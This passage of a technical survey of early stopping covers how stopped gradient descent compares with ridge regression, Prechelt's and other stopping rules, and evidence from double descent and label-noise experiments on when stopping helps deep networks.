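The proof compares the methods one direction at a time. With $x = ts$, the share of the true coefficient still missing is $e^{-x}$ for the stopped run and $1/(1+x)$ for ridge. The first is never larger than the second, so stopping has no more bias than ridge in any direction. It has more variance because it keeps more of the full solution, but the fraction it keeps is at most 1.2985 times the fraction ridge keeps. Variance depends on the square of that fraction, so stopping's variance is at most about 1.69 times ridge's. The bound does not limit how much worse ridge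 can be than stopping.

The gap in error between a stopped run and ridge regression narrows when each method uses its own best setting. Ali and colleagues assumed that the true coefficients are random and equally likely to point in any direction. Over such coefficients, the best stopped run's average error is between 1 and 1.22 times that of the best ridge model. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio was 1.004.

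Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, made the same assumption about the coefficients and proved that the ratio is strictly above 1 except in trivial cases. They also studied gradient descent on the ridge objective itself. If the penalty is at least as strong as the best one for ridge, the error falls all the way to convergence, so stopping early gains nothing. In the two-direction example, this happens because ridge with $L = 0.01$ converges to exactly the ideal fractions, 99% and 50%, and each coefficient approaches its ideal value from below. The peak in Chauvin's phoneme networks similarly disappeared once the penalties were on.

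Stark and Steinberger conclude that explicit regularisation can be nearly as accurate as possible while early stopping cannot. That is right under their assumption, though a shortfall of 0.4%, as in the simulation by Ali and colleagues, would rarely matter. The assumption matters more because it is the most favourable case for ridge. When the true coefficients are equally large on average in every direction, the same $L$ is ideal for all of them.

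The result reverses if the weak direction's true coefficient is 0 instead of 1, so that anything the model learns there is noise. The best stopped run then has an error of 0.0099, against 0.0109 for the best ridge model. Ridge needs a larger $L$ to keep noise out of the weak direction, but that also shrinks the strong coefficient, which should stay almost intact. A run stopped at about $t = 4.6$ has recovered 99% of the strong coefficient and less than 5% of the weak one.

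Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, showed that this advantage can grow without limit. Ali and colleagues had been unable to say whether their bound on prediction error holds for every set of true coefficients or only on average over all directions. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a very broad class of problems, every ridge penalty has a stopping time whose excess error is at most a constant times that of ridge, although the constant can exceed 1.69. The converse fails because, on some problems, the ratio of ridge's error to that of stopping grows as a power of the number of examples, however carefully the user tunes $L$.

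Those are problems in which the true coefficients are concentrated in the strong directions. Wu and colleagues describe them with two numbers. The eigenvalues shrink like $i^{-a}$ from the strongest direction to the weakest, and $r$ measures how concentrated the coefficients are. With the best stopping time, the error shrinks with the number of examples at least as fast as

$$n^{-\frac{2ar}{1+2ar}}$$

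and no method can guarantee a faster rate for the whole class. Ridge matches this rate as long as $r$ is at most 1. Beyond that, further concentration no longer helps it in the worst case, and its rate stays at $n^{-2a/(1+2a)}$. Statisticians call this saturation. For $a = r = 2$, the exponents are $-8/9$ for stopping and $-4/5$ for ridge. Ignoring constant factors, stopping would then have about 3.4 times less error with a million examples. The difference is real but builds up slowly.

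The paper's title also says that implicit regularisation "dominates" explicit regularisation, which is compatible with Stark and Steinberger's seemingly opposite conclusion. Wu and colleagues treat methods as equal if their errors differ by a constant factor, and Stark and Steinberger's gap is no larger than that. Ridge can have lower error by a modest factor when the true coefficients are spread evenly, while stopping can have lower error by a large factor when they are concentrated in strong directions. Concentration seems the more natural assumption for many real tasks, where the features that vary most also tend to be informative, but the theory does not establish that.

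Both theories concern gradient descent that uses all the examples in every step, but most networks train on small batches. Wu and colleagues also compared stopped gradient descent with stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, and found that neither is always better. In one constructed problem, gradient descent's error shrinks no faster than $n^{-0.2}$ at any stopping time, while a single stochastic pass achieves about $(\log n)/n$. Gradient descent cannot do this much worse if the eigenvalues shrink quickly and without sudden gaps. So even in linear regression, the effect of stopping depends partly on how the updates use the data.

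### Other losses and other update rules

The formulas above depend on the squared loss. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, found a looser connection that covers many other losses. It requires the loss $f$ to be convex, which means that the straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The gradient must also change gradually enough for the chosen learning rate. If training starts from zero and reaches the weights $\theta_t$ at time $t$, then for any other weights $z$,

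$$f(\theta_t) - f(z) \le \frac{1}{2t}\left(\lVert z\rVert^2 - \lVert \theta_t - z\rVert^2\right)$$

The proof tracks the squared distance between the current weights and $z$. While the loss is higher than at $z$, each update brings the weights closer to $z$ by an amount that depends on the difference in loss. Adding up these reductions over the run gives the inequality. A model with an explicit penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ satisfies a similar inequality, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/2t$ and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ in place of $\lVert\theta_t - z\rVert^2$. Statisticians often start from this second inequality when they analyse penalised models, so they can analyse stopped runs in much the same way.

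For least squares, the inequality uses ridge penalties on either side of the match $L = 1/t$. The stopped run's value on the ridge objective with $L = 1/(2t)$ is at least the minimum of that objective and at most the minimum of the ridge objective with $L = 2/t$. This bounds the sum of loss and penalty, but constrains the weights themselves less tightly.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that, for any smooth convex loss, the stopped and penalised weights differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. The angle limit is a meaningful restriction in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, but it still allows quite different predictions. For logistic regression, the simplest classifier with a cross-entropy loss,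 the distance between the two sets of weights can grow without limit in the worst case.

Logistic regression also gives a stronger reason to stop than least squares. When there are more weights than examples, the model can usually classify every training example correctly. It can then keep lowering its training loss by scaling up its weights, which makes it more confident, including about its mistakes on new inputs. The same paper proves that the test loss grows without bound as training continues. For a broad class of these problems, the number of examples a stopped run needs grows only polynomially as the target error rate shrinks, while the number needed by any model that fits all the training labels grows exponentially.

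The penalty that stopping resembles depends on the update rule. Paik and colleagues also analysed exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding a correction to it. Stopping this method early resembles adding a penalty on relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. Their error bound for this method grows with the logarithm of the number of features, much more slowly than the bound for ordinary gradient descent.

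### What does not carry over to deep networks

The derivation for least squares relies on fixed directions, each with its own constant rate. In a deep network, training changes the features that the hidden layers compute. The loss is also not convex in the weights, so the inequality of Paik and colleagues does not apply.

The linear theory applies approximately to a neural network if its weights hardly move during training. The network's output is then approximately a linear function of the changes in its weights, and the gradient of the output with respect to each weight acts as a fixed feature. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) applies this to fine-tuning, in which an already trained network is trained further on a new task. Stopping early then acts roughly like a ridge penalty on the weights' distance from their pre-trained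 values rather than from zero. The same holds in linear regression from any starting point, because a short run changes the initial weights only slightly. The paper sets the penalty equal to the training time, but the penalty should fall as training time increases, as in $L = 1/t$. Weight decay towards zero is a poor substitute for early stopping in fine-tuning because it would also erode what the network learned before.

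*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) drops the assumption that the features stay fixed. It finds that, in very wide networks trained by gradient flow, early stopping exactly matches a penalty on the length of the path the weights travel. Training with this penalty follows the same path as training without it, but stops partway along. The result is general, but it explains less than the ridge match. The path length depends on the whole run, so one cannot compute the penalty from the final weights, and the result does not show which kinds of function the penalty favours.

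In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure implicit penalties instead of deriving them. At the minimum of a penalised loss, the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the training loss. They therefore treated a trained model as if it were at such a minimum, computed the gradient of its training loss, and looked for a penalty with the opposite gradient.

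Rudoler and colleagues first checked the method on linear regression with 10 features, where the formula of Ali and colleagues gives the correct penalty. That penalty is a symmetric matrix with 55 unknown entries, but one stopped run supplies only 10 equations. By combining runs on different targets, they recovered the matrix essentially exactly. From a single run they could fit only a simplified penalty with 10 entries. This penalty differed from the true matrix, but training with it gave exactly the same weights as stopping early. A penalty that reproduces one trained model therefore may not describe the training method that produced the model.

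Rudoler and colleagues applied the method to dropout in deep networks. Dropout randomly switches off hidden units during training, and theorists have likened it to a squared penalty on the weights. For classifiers of handwritten digits, they estimated the best-fitting ridge penalty and then retrained the networks with that penalty in place of dropout. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.86% without it and 97.85% with the estimated penalty. The penalty did not improve accuracy, and it had explained only a small part of the gradient. They did not try to recover an early-stopping penalty from a deep network, so the comparison with ridge remains untested there. The dropout result is still a reason for caution, because it shows that a resemblance derived for linear models can be of almost no use in a deep network.

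Dodier had raised a more basic objection in the 1990s, that the outcome of early stopping depends on where training starts and which path it takes, and a description of the loss near its minimum includes neither. Statisticians often use such a description to apply results for linear models to nonlinear networks, because with enough data the two have similar losses near the minimum. Amari and colleagues' analysis, which found almost no benefit from stopping, relied on this kind of local description.

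The prediction that noise makes late training harmful can also fail. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image classifiers with random labels on 20% of the examples. Small networks and models with fixed features became worse late in training, much as the bias-variance account would suggest. Large, deep convolutional networks fitted all the random labels with almost no rise in test error. The paper also describes a solvable model with fixed features in which test error is lowest only once the model fits every label, but this model does not explain how a deep network learns features that produce the same behaviour.

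## Choosing when to stop: Prechelt's comparison of rules

The simplest stopping rule ends training as soon as validation error is higher than at the previous check. It works well on the smooth U-shaped curves in textbooks. Prechelt compared such a curve with one he had measured from a small network with two hidden layers of four units each. The network's validation error passed through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. Four of these minima set a new lowest error, and the lowest of all came at epoch 205.

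A run that stopped at the first rise would have missed that minimum, though it might not have lost much. The error at epoch 205 was only 1.1% lower than at the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, and training until epoch 400 to find it took about seven times as long as stopping shortly after epoch 45. In Prechelt's experience, the first minimum was never hugely worse than later ones, but he could not tell from the early part of a curve whether a better one would follow.

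Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, attributes the bumps partly to the updates, which take finite steps and can change bias and variance abruptly, and partly to the validation set, which only estimates the true error. Some bumps would remain without either cause. He points out that even a linear network with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs can have up to $n$ minima.

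### Three families of rules

Prechelt's rules all return the checkpoint with the lowest validation error so far, and differ only in when they halt the run. Let $E_{va}(t)$ be the validation error after epoch $t$, and $E_{opt}(t)$ the lowest validation error up to then. The generalisation loss is the percentage by which the current error exceeds the lowest:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right)$$

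The rule $GL_\alpha$ halts the run once this exceeds a threshold $\alpha$.

A rise in validation error may be temporary if the network is still learning quickly. Prechelt therefore also measured progress on the training error $E_{tr}$ over the last $k$ epochs, which he called a strip:

$$P_k(t) = 1000\left(\frac{\sum_{t'=t-k+1}^{t} E_{tr}(t')}{k\,\min_{t'} E_{tr}(t')} - 1\right)$$

The minimum is taken over the same strip. If training error over five epochs is 22, 21, 20.5, 20.3 and 20.2, the average is 3% above the minimum, so $P_5$, which is measured in parts per thousand, is about 30. The progress quotient rule $PQ_\alpha$ stops training once $GL(t)/P_k(t)$ exceeds $\alpha$, so it allows a larger rise in validation error while training error is falling fast.

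The rule $UP_s$ stops a run when validation error has risen in $s$ successive strips, regardless of the size of the rises. Prechelt used strips of five epochs and checked validation error at the end of each. Since none of these rules is guaranteed to stop a run, he also stopped when progress fell below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs.

An invented run shows how the rules can disagree:

| Epoch | Validation error (%) | $GL$ | $P_5$ | $GL/P_5$ |
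|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30.0 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 15 | 25.8 | 3.2 | 30 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 24.0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 25 | 24.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 24.4 | 1.7 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 35 | 23.0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 40 | 23.8 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 45 | 24.6 | 7.0 | 3 | 2.32 |

$GL_2$ and $UP_1$, which stops at the first rise, both halt at epoch 15 and keep the checkpoint from epoch 10, with an error of 25.0%. $UP_2$ halts at epoch 30 and keeps the checkpoint from epoch 20, with an error of 24.0%. $PQ_{0.5}$ does not halt at the rise at epoch 15 because training error is still falling quickly. It halts at epoch 40 and keeps the checkpoint from epoch 35, with an error of 23.0%. $GL_5$ keeps the same checkpoint but halts five epochs later. The threshold matters as much as the family, since $GL_2$ is among the first rules to halt and $GL_5$ is the last.

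### What slower rules gain

Prechelt compared 14 rules from these families on 12 real-data problems with 214 to 7,200 examples each. He split each problem's data in three different ways and trained 12 network architectures three times on each split, for a total of 1,296 runs. The largest networks had 32 hidden units. He applied all 14 rules to every run, so differences between rules are not due to random starting weights.

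The table shows six of the rules. Training time and test error are relative to $GL_2$. The last column is the share of runs in which the rule found the lowest validation error of all 14 rules.

| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $UP_2$ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| $GL_2$ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| $UP_4$ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| $GL_5$ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
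| $UP_6$ | 2.38 | 0.990 | 74% |
| $PQ_3$ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

Switching from $UP_2$, the fastest rule, to $PQ_3$ lowers test error by about 4% in relative terms (from 10% to about 9.6%, for example) but takes four times as long to train. Two-thirds of that improvement comes from switching from $UP_2$ to $GL_2$, which takes 1.3 times as long. Switching from $GL_2$ to $PQ_3$ gives the remaining third and triples the training time. Much of the extra time is wasted, because training with $PQ_3$ lasts on average about three times as long as it takes to reach the checkpoint that is kept.

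Prechelt recommends a fast rule unless a gain of a few per cent justifies several times the computation. He suggests a $GL$ rule for someone who trains several networks and keeps the best, since $GL$ rules most often find the lowest validation error for the time they take. For the best average result from a single run, he prefers $PQ$ if the network overfits very little and $UP$ otherwise. These preferences are weaker than the overall trade-off between training time and error, and they depend on the problem. The $GL$ rules did very badly on one problem, for which one of the three splits was chronological instead of random.

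The study compares stopping rules only with one another, so the 4% is the advantage of slow rules over fast ones. It doesn't measure how much early stopping improves on training to the end. All the networks were tiny by current standards, and every update used the whole training set.

### Patience

The usual rule today, patience, is closest to $UP_s$. Patience counts the checks since the last new minimum, whereas $UP_s$ requires $s$ checks in a row, each worse than the one before. If validation error goes 23.0, 23.8, 23.6, 23.9, 23.7, a patience of two checks stops the run at the third value, while $UP_2$ never stops it. With the same number of checks, patience never stops later than $UP_s$, because $s$ rises in a row are also $s$ checks without a new minimum.

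In Keras, the default patience is 0, so training stops at the first epoch without an improvement. This rule fails on Prechelt's curve, and users have to raise the patience to get past a bump. R Documentation's *callback_early_stopping* defines another setting, `min_delta`, as the smallest change that counts as an improvement. Raising `min_delta` makes training stop sooner, whereas raising the threshold in $GL_\alpha$ makes it stop later.

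The quantity to monitor also matters. Apicella and colleagues trained networks on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections, and compared stopping after 20 epochs without improvement with choosing a checkpoint after the full run. No criterion was best in every setting. After a full run, selecting by the measure of interest, such as accuracy, often worked at least as well as selecting by validation loss. With the 20-epoch rule, selecting by that measure could leave a larger gap to the best checkpoint, probably because accuracy on a small validation set changes in jumps. It can stay level for 20 epochs while the network is still improving, and a tie counts as no improvement.

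### The cost of held-out data

All these rules need validation examples that could otherwise be used for training. Amari and colleagues found that, when examples are plentiful, even ideal stopping reduces generalisation error only about as much as removing half a weight from the network would. Their argument for $m$ weights and $n$ examples is as follows.

After full training, the expected test loss exceeds its minimum by about $m/(2n)$, because the fitted weights differ randomly from the true ones. Near the end of training, the weights approach their final values in an almost straight line. Stopping early helps only if an earlier point on this line is closer to the true weights than the endpoint is, which happens half the time if every direction of approach is equally likely. Even then the gain is small, because in many dimensions a random line is nearly perpendicular to the direction of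 the true weights. Stopping at the closest point reduces the squared distance to them by an average fraction of only $1/m$. Averaged over both cases, ideal stopping therefore removes $1/(2m)$ of the excess loss, or 0.5% for 100 weights.

Without knowledge of the ideal moment, the user has to hold out a fraction $h$ of the examples. The excess loss is then

$$\frac{2m-1}{4(1-h)n} + \frac{1}{4hn}$$

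The first term grows as the training set shrinks, and the second grows as the validation set becomes too small to locate the stopping point. With 100 weights, the best fraction of the data to hold out for validation is about 7%, which makes the sum 14% higher than the excess loss from training on all the data to the end. A two-to-one split, like the one in Prechelt's example, would make the sum 51% higher than that same loss.

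The calculation assumes that the network can reproduce the true process, that there are many examples per weight, that the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct answer, and that every change in the weights changes the network's predictions. Amari and colleagues simulated networks with 108 weights to test how many examples are needed for the theory to hold. With more than about 30 examples per weight, training on all the data to the end was best, as the theory predicts. With fewer, using held-out data to decide when to stop reduced the error considerably, and the formula still gave a good estimate of how much data to hold out.

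Prechelt objected that the theory does not cover the more common case, in which examples are scarce. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, for instance, the formula gives a validation set of about 35 examples, far too few for comparing checkpoints.

### Rules that need no validation set

If the main cost of validation is lost training data, one solution is to find the stopping point from the training data alone. Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, did this with the gradient. The training gradient is an average over a finite sample, so it would not be exactly zero even where the gradient over all possible data is zero. Let $g_k$ be the training gradient for weight $k$ and $v_k$ its variance from one example to the next. Chance alone would give $g_k$ a variance of about $v_k/n$. The rule halts the run when the squared gradients, averaged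 over all $m$ weights, are smaller than chance would produce:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{g_k^2}{v_k/n} < 1$$

For example, if one weight's gradient has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 100 examples, chance alone would produce an average gradient of about 0.03 in size. A measured gradient of 0.02 probably reflects this particular sample more than anything that would help on new data. When training on small batches, $n$ is the batch size. Computing the variances as well as the gradient takes about 1.25 times as much computation as the gradient alone.

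The gradient rule did best where data were scarce. On a breast cancer dataset with 200 training examples, Mahsereci and colleagues held out 60 for comparison, but the validation loss fell throughout the run, so it never indicated when to stop. The gradient rule used all 200 examples. It did not stop at the best point, but its test loss was still lower than at any point in the run with held-out data. On images of handwritten digits, with 10,000 validation images available, the rule did as well as or better than validation in three runs with small batches. With full-batch training it stopped too early, at a test loss of about 0.12 against 0.09.

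The gradient-based rule can find a plausible stopping point if test error is going to rise, but a small gradient does not show whether it will. When Mahsereci and colleagues chose starting weights from which the model could not overfit, the rule still stopped training and left the model undertrained.

The discrepancy principle from the first inverse-problem methods uses the noise level instead. Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, extended it to linear regression trained on one randomly chosen example at a time. If the root-mean-square noise in the targets is at most $\delta$, the run halts at the first update where

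$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\lVert Xb - y\rVert \le c\,\delta$$

With noise level $\delta = 0.1$ and safety factor $c = 1.2$, training stops when the root-mean-square training error reaches 0.12. For full-batch gradient descent, any $c$ above 1 works. Choosing examples at random keeps the training error somewhat above the noise level, so Jahn and colleagues require $c > 1/(1-\nu)$, where $\nu$ is proportional to the learning rate and at most 1/4. At $\nu = 1/4$, $c$ must exceed 4/3.

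Under further conditions on the features and the true coefficients, the error at the stopping point provably shrinks with the noise as fast as any method can guarantee. The user does not need to know how the true coefficients are distributed. In simulations that met the requirement on $c$, every run halted, and the median error was at most 1% above that of full-batch descent with the same rule. The requirement is stricter than necessary, but some margin is needed. With $c = 1.01$ and $\nu = 1/4$, 98% of the runs in one setting did not halt within the time allowed.

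In practice, the noise level $\delta$ is usually unknown. Jahn and colleagues cite a classical result that, if the noise can be arbitrary, no stopping rule that doesn't use $\delta$ can guarantee convergence to the true solution as the noise vanishes. When the noise is random, there are rules that don't need $\delta$.

Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, calculate a stopping time before training starts. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. For linear models it gives an upper bound on the expected absolute error on new data. Apart from a constant, the bound is

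$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert x_i^\top b - y_i\rvert + \frac{2R\lVert b\rVert}{\sqrt n}$$

where $R$ is a limit on the size of the inputs. Training lowers the first term and raises the second as the coefficients grow, and the rule stops where the sum first ceases to fall. Since the path of $b$ in linear regression has an exact formula, no training run is needed to find that point.

To test the rule on a neural network, Hoang and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s, froze its hidden layers, and retrained only the ten output weights on 10,000 images. The bound was lowest at step 357 and the test error at step 356. Stopping early made little difference, however, because test error was 0.1166 at the best step and 0.1172 at convergence. The experiment had 1,000 examples per weight, a regime in which Amari and colleagues found stopping unnecessary. With 256 features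 and only 512 examples from a heavy-tailed distribution, the rule stopped at step 0 and returned an untrained model. It also generally fails this way when weights outnumber examples.

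## Image classifiers trained on random labels: when stopping early is unnecessary

In 2020 Rice and colleagues wrote that it was common practice in deep learning to train large networks for as long as possible. For large image classifiers, validation error often never started to rise. This was surprising, because such networks can memorise their training sets, including any mistakes in them.

### Memorising labels and still generalising

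In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed how easily networks memorise. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives their results for Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.6 million weights.

| Labels | Random crops | Weight decay | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
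|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | 100 | 89.05 |
| True | yes | no | 100 | 89.31 |
| True | no | yes | 100 | 86.03 |
| True | no | no | 100 | 85.75 |
| Random | no | no | 100 | 9.78 |

The last two rows show the same network trained without explicit regularisation. With random labels, it memorises the whole training set and does no better on new images than random guessing among the ten classes. With true labels, it also fits the whole training set, but it classifies 86% of new images correctly. The number of weights therefore cannot explain why it generalises. Explicit regularisation raises accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points, nearly all of it from random crops.

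Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much early stopping might help by comparing each network's current test accuracy with its best so far. Early stopping could have improved the test accuracy of some networks trained without other regularisers, but it did not necessarily help on CIFAR-10. The 2018 review *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* concluded from such findings that good generalisation does not depend on early stopping.

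When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They reported test error only after convergence, so stopping earlier might have lowered it.

Theorists later studied benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts well. This can happen when a model has enough spare capacity to fit each wrong label with a change that hardly affects its other predictions. As Boncoraglio and Zdeborová point out, benign overfitting doesn't imply that the final model is better than earlier ones from the same run. If a network reaches a test error of 8% at epoch 50 and ends at 10%, its overfitting may count as benign, but stopping at epoch 50 would still remove a fifth of its test errors.

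### Double descent

Double descent gave people another reason to train large networks for a long time. In the classical account, test error falls and then rises as a model gets larger. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported that it can fall again once the model is large enough to fit every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues then found the same pattern within a single training run. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect with 18-layer networks trained for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 15% of the labels wrong.

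Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a single explanation for both curves. They defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) describes their hypothesis that effective complexity grows with training time as well as with network size. Test error is highest when effective complexity is close to the size of the training set. The model can then only just fit the wrong labels, and fitting them distorts its other predictions. More weights or more epochs let it fit them with less distortion.

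Test error does not always fall a second time. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), which used 20% noisy labels, the second fall occurred only in networks above a certain width. In narrower networks, the training loss stopped falling and test error did not recover within 4,000 epochs.

The second fall matters when choosing a checkpoint only if it ends below the first minimum. If it does, a stopping rule with low patience will end training before reaching that lower point, as in the noisier of the two-direction regression examples above.

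Double descent now looks less peculiar to deep learning than it did in 2019. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows nearly the same curve for a linear model and for a deep network, and Krogh and Hertz had analysed the linear case in 1992. The curve in model size also relies on parameter count to measure complexity, which *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes may be a poor measure for nonlinear models. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) instead estimated how many parameters a network effectively uses when it predicts on test images. Once networks were large enough to fit all the training data, this number fell as they grew further. By that measure, models become simpler again during the second descent, which fits the classical account.

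### Cats, dogs and automobiles

Early stopping should be most useful when many labels are wrong. In October 2026, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested this on 7,000 CIFAR-10 photographs: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles randomly labelled cat or dog. Nothing in a picture of a car predicts its label, so a network can fit these labels only by memorising them. During training, the researchers tracked the memorisation error, the share of automobiles whose assigned label the network gets wrong, and the test error on 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs.

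They compared six architectures at three sizes, with roughly 1, 10 and 100 weights per training image. The simplest had fixed random convolutional features, so training changed only its output weights. Three others had two, four and six layers, and the last two were deeper residual networks, in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers. All but the simplest trained for 1,500 epochs at a constant learning rate, without weight decay or data augmentation. Each curve averages about 30 runs.

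Test error clearly rose late in training only in the fixed-feature models and the smaller or shallower networks. In the larger deep networks, test error was lowest after the memorisation error had reached zero, and it hardly rose afterwards. Stopping before these networks had memorised the automobiles would have made them slightly worse at classifying cats and dogs.

The test set contains no cars, so a network might learn separate responses to the randomly labelled cars without changing how it classifies cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with the random labels on cats and dogs. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again did best after memorising every label. They then worsened less than the shallow networks, although the late decline was still visible in some architectures.

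Test error rose little late in training in either version of the experiment under a more common training recipe with cross-entropy loss, shifted and mirrored images, and a falling learning rate. With automobiles, this held for a residual network even when 80% of the training labels were random, although the level at which test error settled varied a lot.

These results are error rates, which don't reflect how confident a network is. With cross-entropy, the networks' training loss kept falling after they had fit every label, which means they became more confident. As in logistic regression, this can raise the test loss without changing the number of mistakes, so someone who needs reliable probabilities may still want an earlier checkpoint. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová propose that large, deep and accurate image classifiers do not benefit from early stopping even with extensive label noise. Their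 evidence comes from one two-class task with small photographs, so the general claim is still a conjecture.

### A kernel with a built-in penalty

To see how memorising noise could be harmless, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a model that they could solve exactly. The inputs are random points in a space with many dimensions. For most training examples a hidden linear rule determines the label, $+1$ or $-1$, but a fraction $\varepsilon$ have random labels. The learner is a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input $x$ with every training input $x_i$:

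$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,k(x_i, x)$$

The kernel $k$ is a fixed measure of similarity, and training adjusts only the coefficients $a_i$.

In many dimensions, two unrelated inputs are almost perpendicular. Their similarity is then nearly a linear function of their inner product, the sum of the products of their coordinates. The similarity of an input to itself is higher than that linear function would give. Apart from a constant that does not affect the errors, the matrix of similarities between training inputs is therefore approximately

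$$K \approx \mu_1^2\, C + \mu_\star^2\, I$$

where $C$ contains the inner products, divided by the number of dimensions, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term connects different examples, so the model can use it to learn the shared rule. The second compares each training input only with itself. It lets the model change its output at one training input with almost no effect on new inputs, which is what memorising a random label requires.

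Once the model has fitted every training label, it predicts on new inputs just as a ridge regression would. Along a direction in which $C$ has eigenvalue $s$, it keeps a fraction

$$\frac{s}{s+b}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}$$

of the full linear solution, the same fraction that ridge keeps with a penalty of $b$. The ratio $b$ is thus a penalty built into the kernel, although the loss contains none. Whether early stopping helps depends on how $b$ compares with the best ridge penalty for the data:

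$$b_c = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

This is a ratio of noise to signal, like Krogh and Hertz's formula for the best weight decay. It equals 1.45 when 20% of the labels are random. Even with no random labels it is 0.57, because a linear function cannot exactly reproduce labels that are all $+1$ or $-1$. With 20% random labels, the three regimes are as follows.

| Built-in penalty $b$ | Test error during training | Best model |
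|---|---|---|
| Below 1.45 | Falls, then rises | An earlier checkpoint |
| 1.45 | Falls until the model fits every label | The final one, with the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any time |
| Above 1.45 | Falls until the model fits every label | The final one, but a kernel with a smaller $b$ would do better |

More label noise raises $b_c$, so early stopping can help a kernel on one dataset but not on another. For a kernel with $b = 1.89$, stopping early helps only if more than 26% of the labels are random. In the cases that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plot for this kernel, early stopping lowers test error by at most about 0.4 percentage points. The number of training examples affects the size of the gain but not the 26% threshold.

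When $b$ is too small, the user can also compensate by adding an explicit ridge penalty. This gives the lowest error in the table, and a stopped run comes close but never matches it. As in Stark and Steinberger's regression results, ridge benefits here from the assumption that the true rule is equally likely to point in any direction. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note that the boundary could move if the rule aligned with particular directions in the data.

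A kernel's built-in penalty is fixed before training, whereas a deep network learns its features, so the behaviour of deep networks remains unexplained. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not show that these learned features amount to something like $b = b_c$, or explain why depth would help. When they trained several kernels on the photographs, test error rose late in training for some and not for others. A kernel without the late rise was not necessarily the most accurate, so the lack of one is not evidence that a model is good.

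### Why shallow networks get worse

Two 2025 analyses of shallow networks that do learn features found that fitting noise eventually does harm. Shallow networks also got worse late in training in the experiment with automobiles.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units. The targets depend on a single hidden direction in the inputs, plus noise. If the output weights start small, the network first finds that direction, and training and test error fall together. Test error then stays roughly level for a long time. After a time proportional to $m$, the network starts to fit the noise and test error rises. The hidden units also turn away from the direction they had found, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. The final network predicts only about as well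 as a kernel method that learns no features.

The delay arises because a network with small output weights cannot produce a function irregular enough to fit noise. The weights have to grow to a size of about $\sqrt{m}$, which takes longer in a wider network. Doubling both the width and the amount of data roughly doubles the time before overfitting. A run of fixed length can therefore appear to avoid overfitting in a large network only because it ends too soon. This cannot fully explain the results with cats and dogs, since those networks did memorise all the random labels.

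Montanari and Urbani derived this description using approximations from statistical physics and checked it against simulated networks. They proved a weaker result, that the gap between training and test error stays small for a time that grows with the network's width.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analysed a small convolutional network trained with some labels flipped. One part of each input reveals the true class and the other is random noise. At first the network fits all the correctly labelled examples and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true classes. Later it memorises the noise in many of the mislabelled examples. If the inputs have enough dimensions, stopping between these stages provably gives a tiny test error. At convergence the test error is at least half the flip rate, or 5% if a tenth of the labels in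 each class are flipped.

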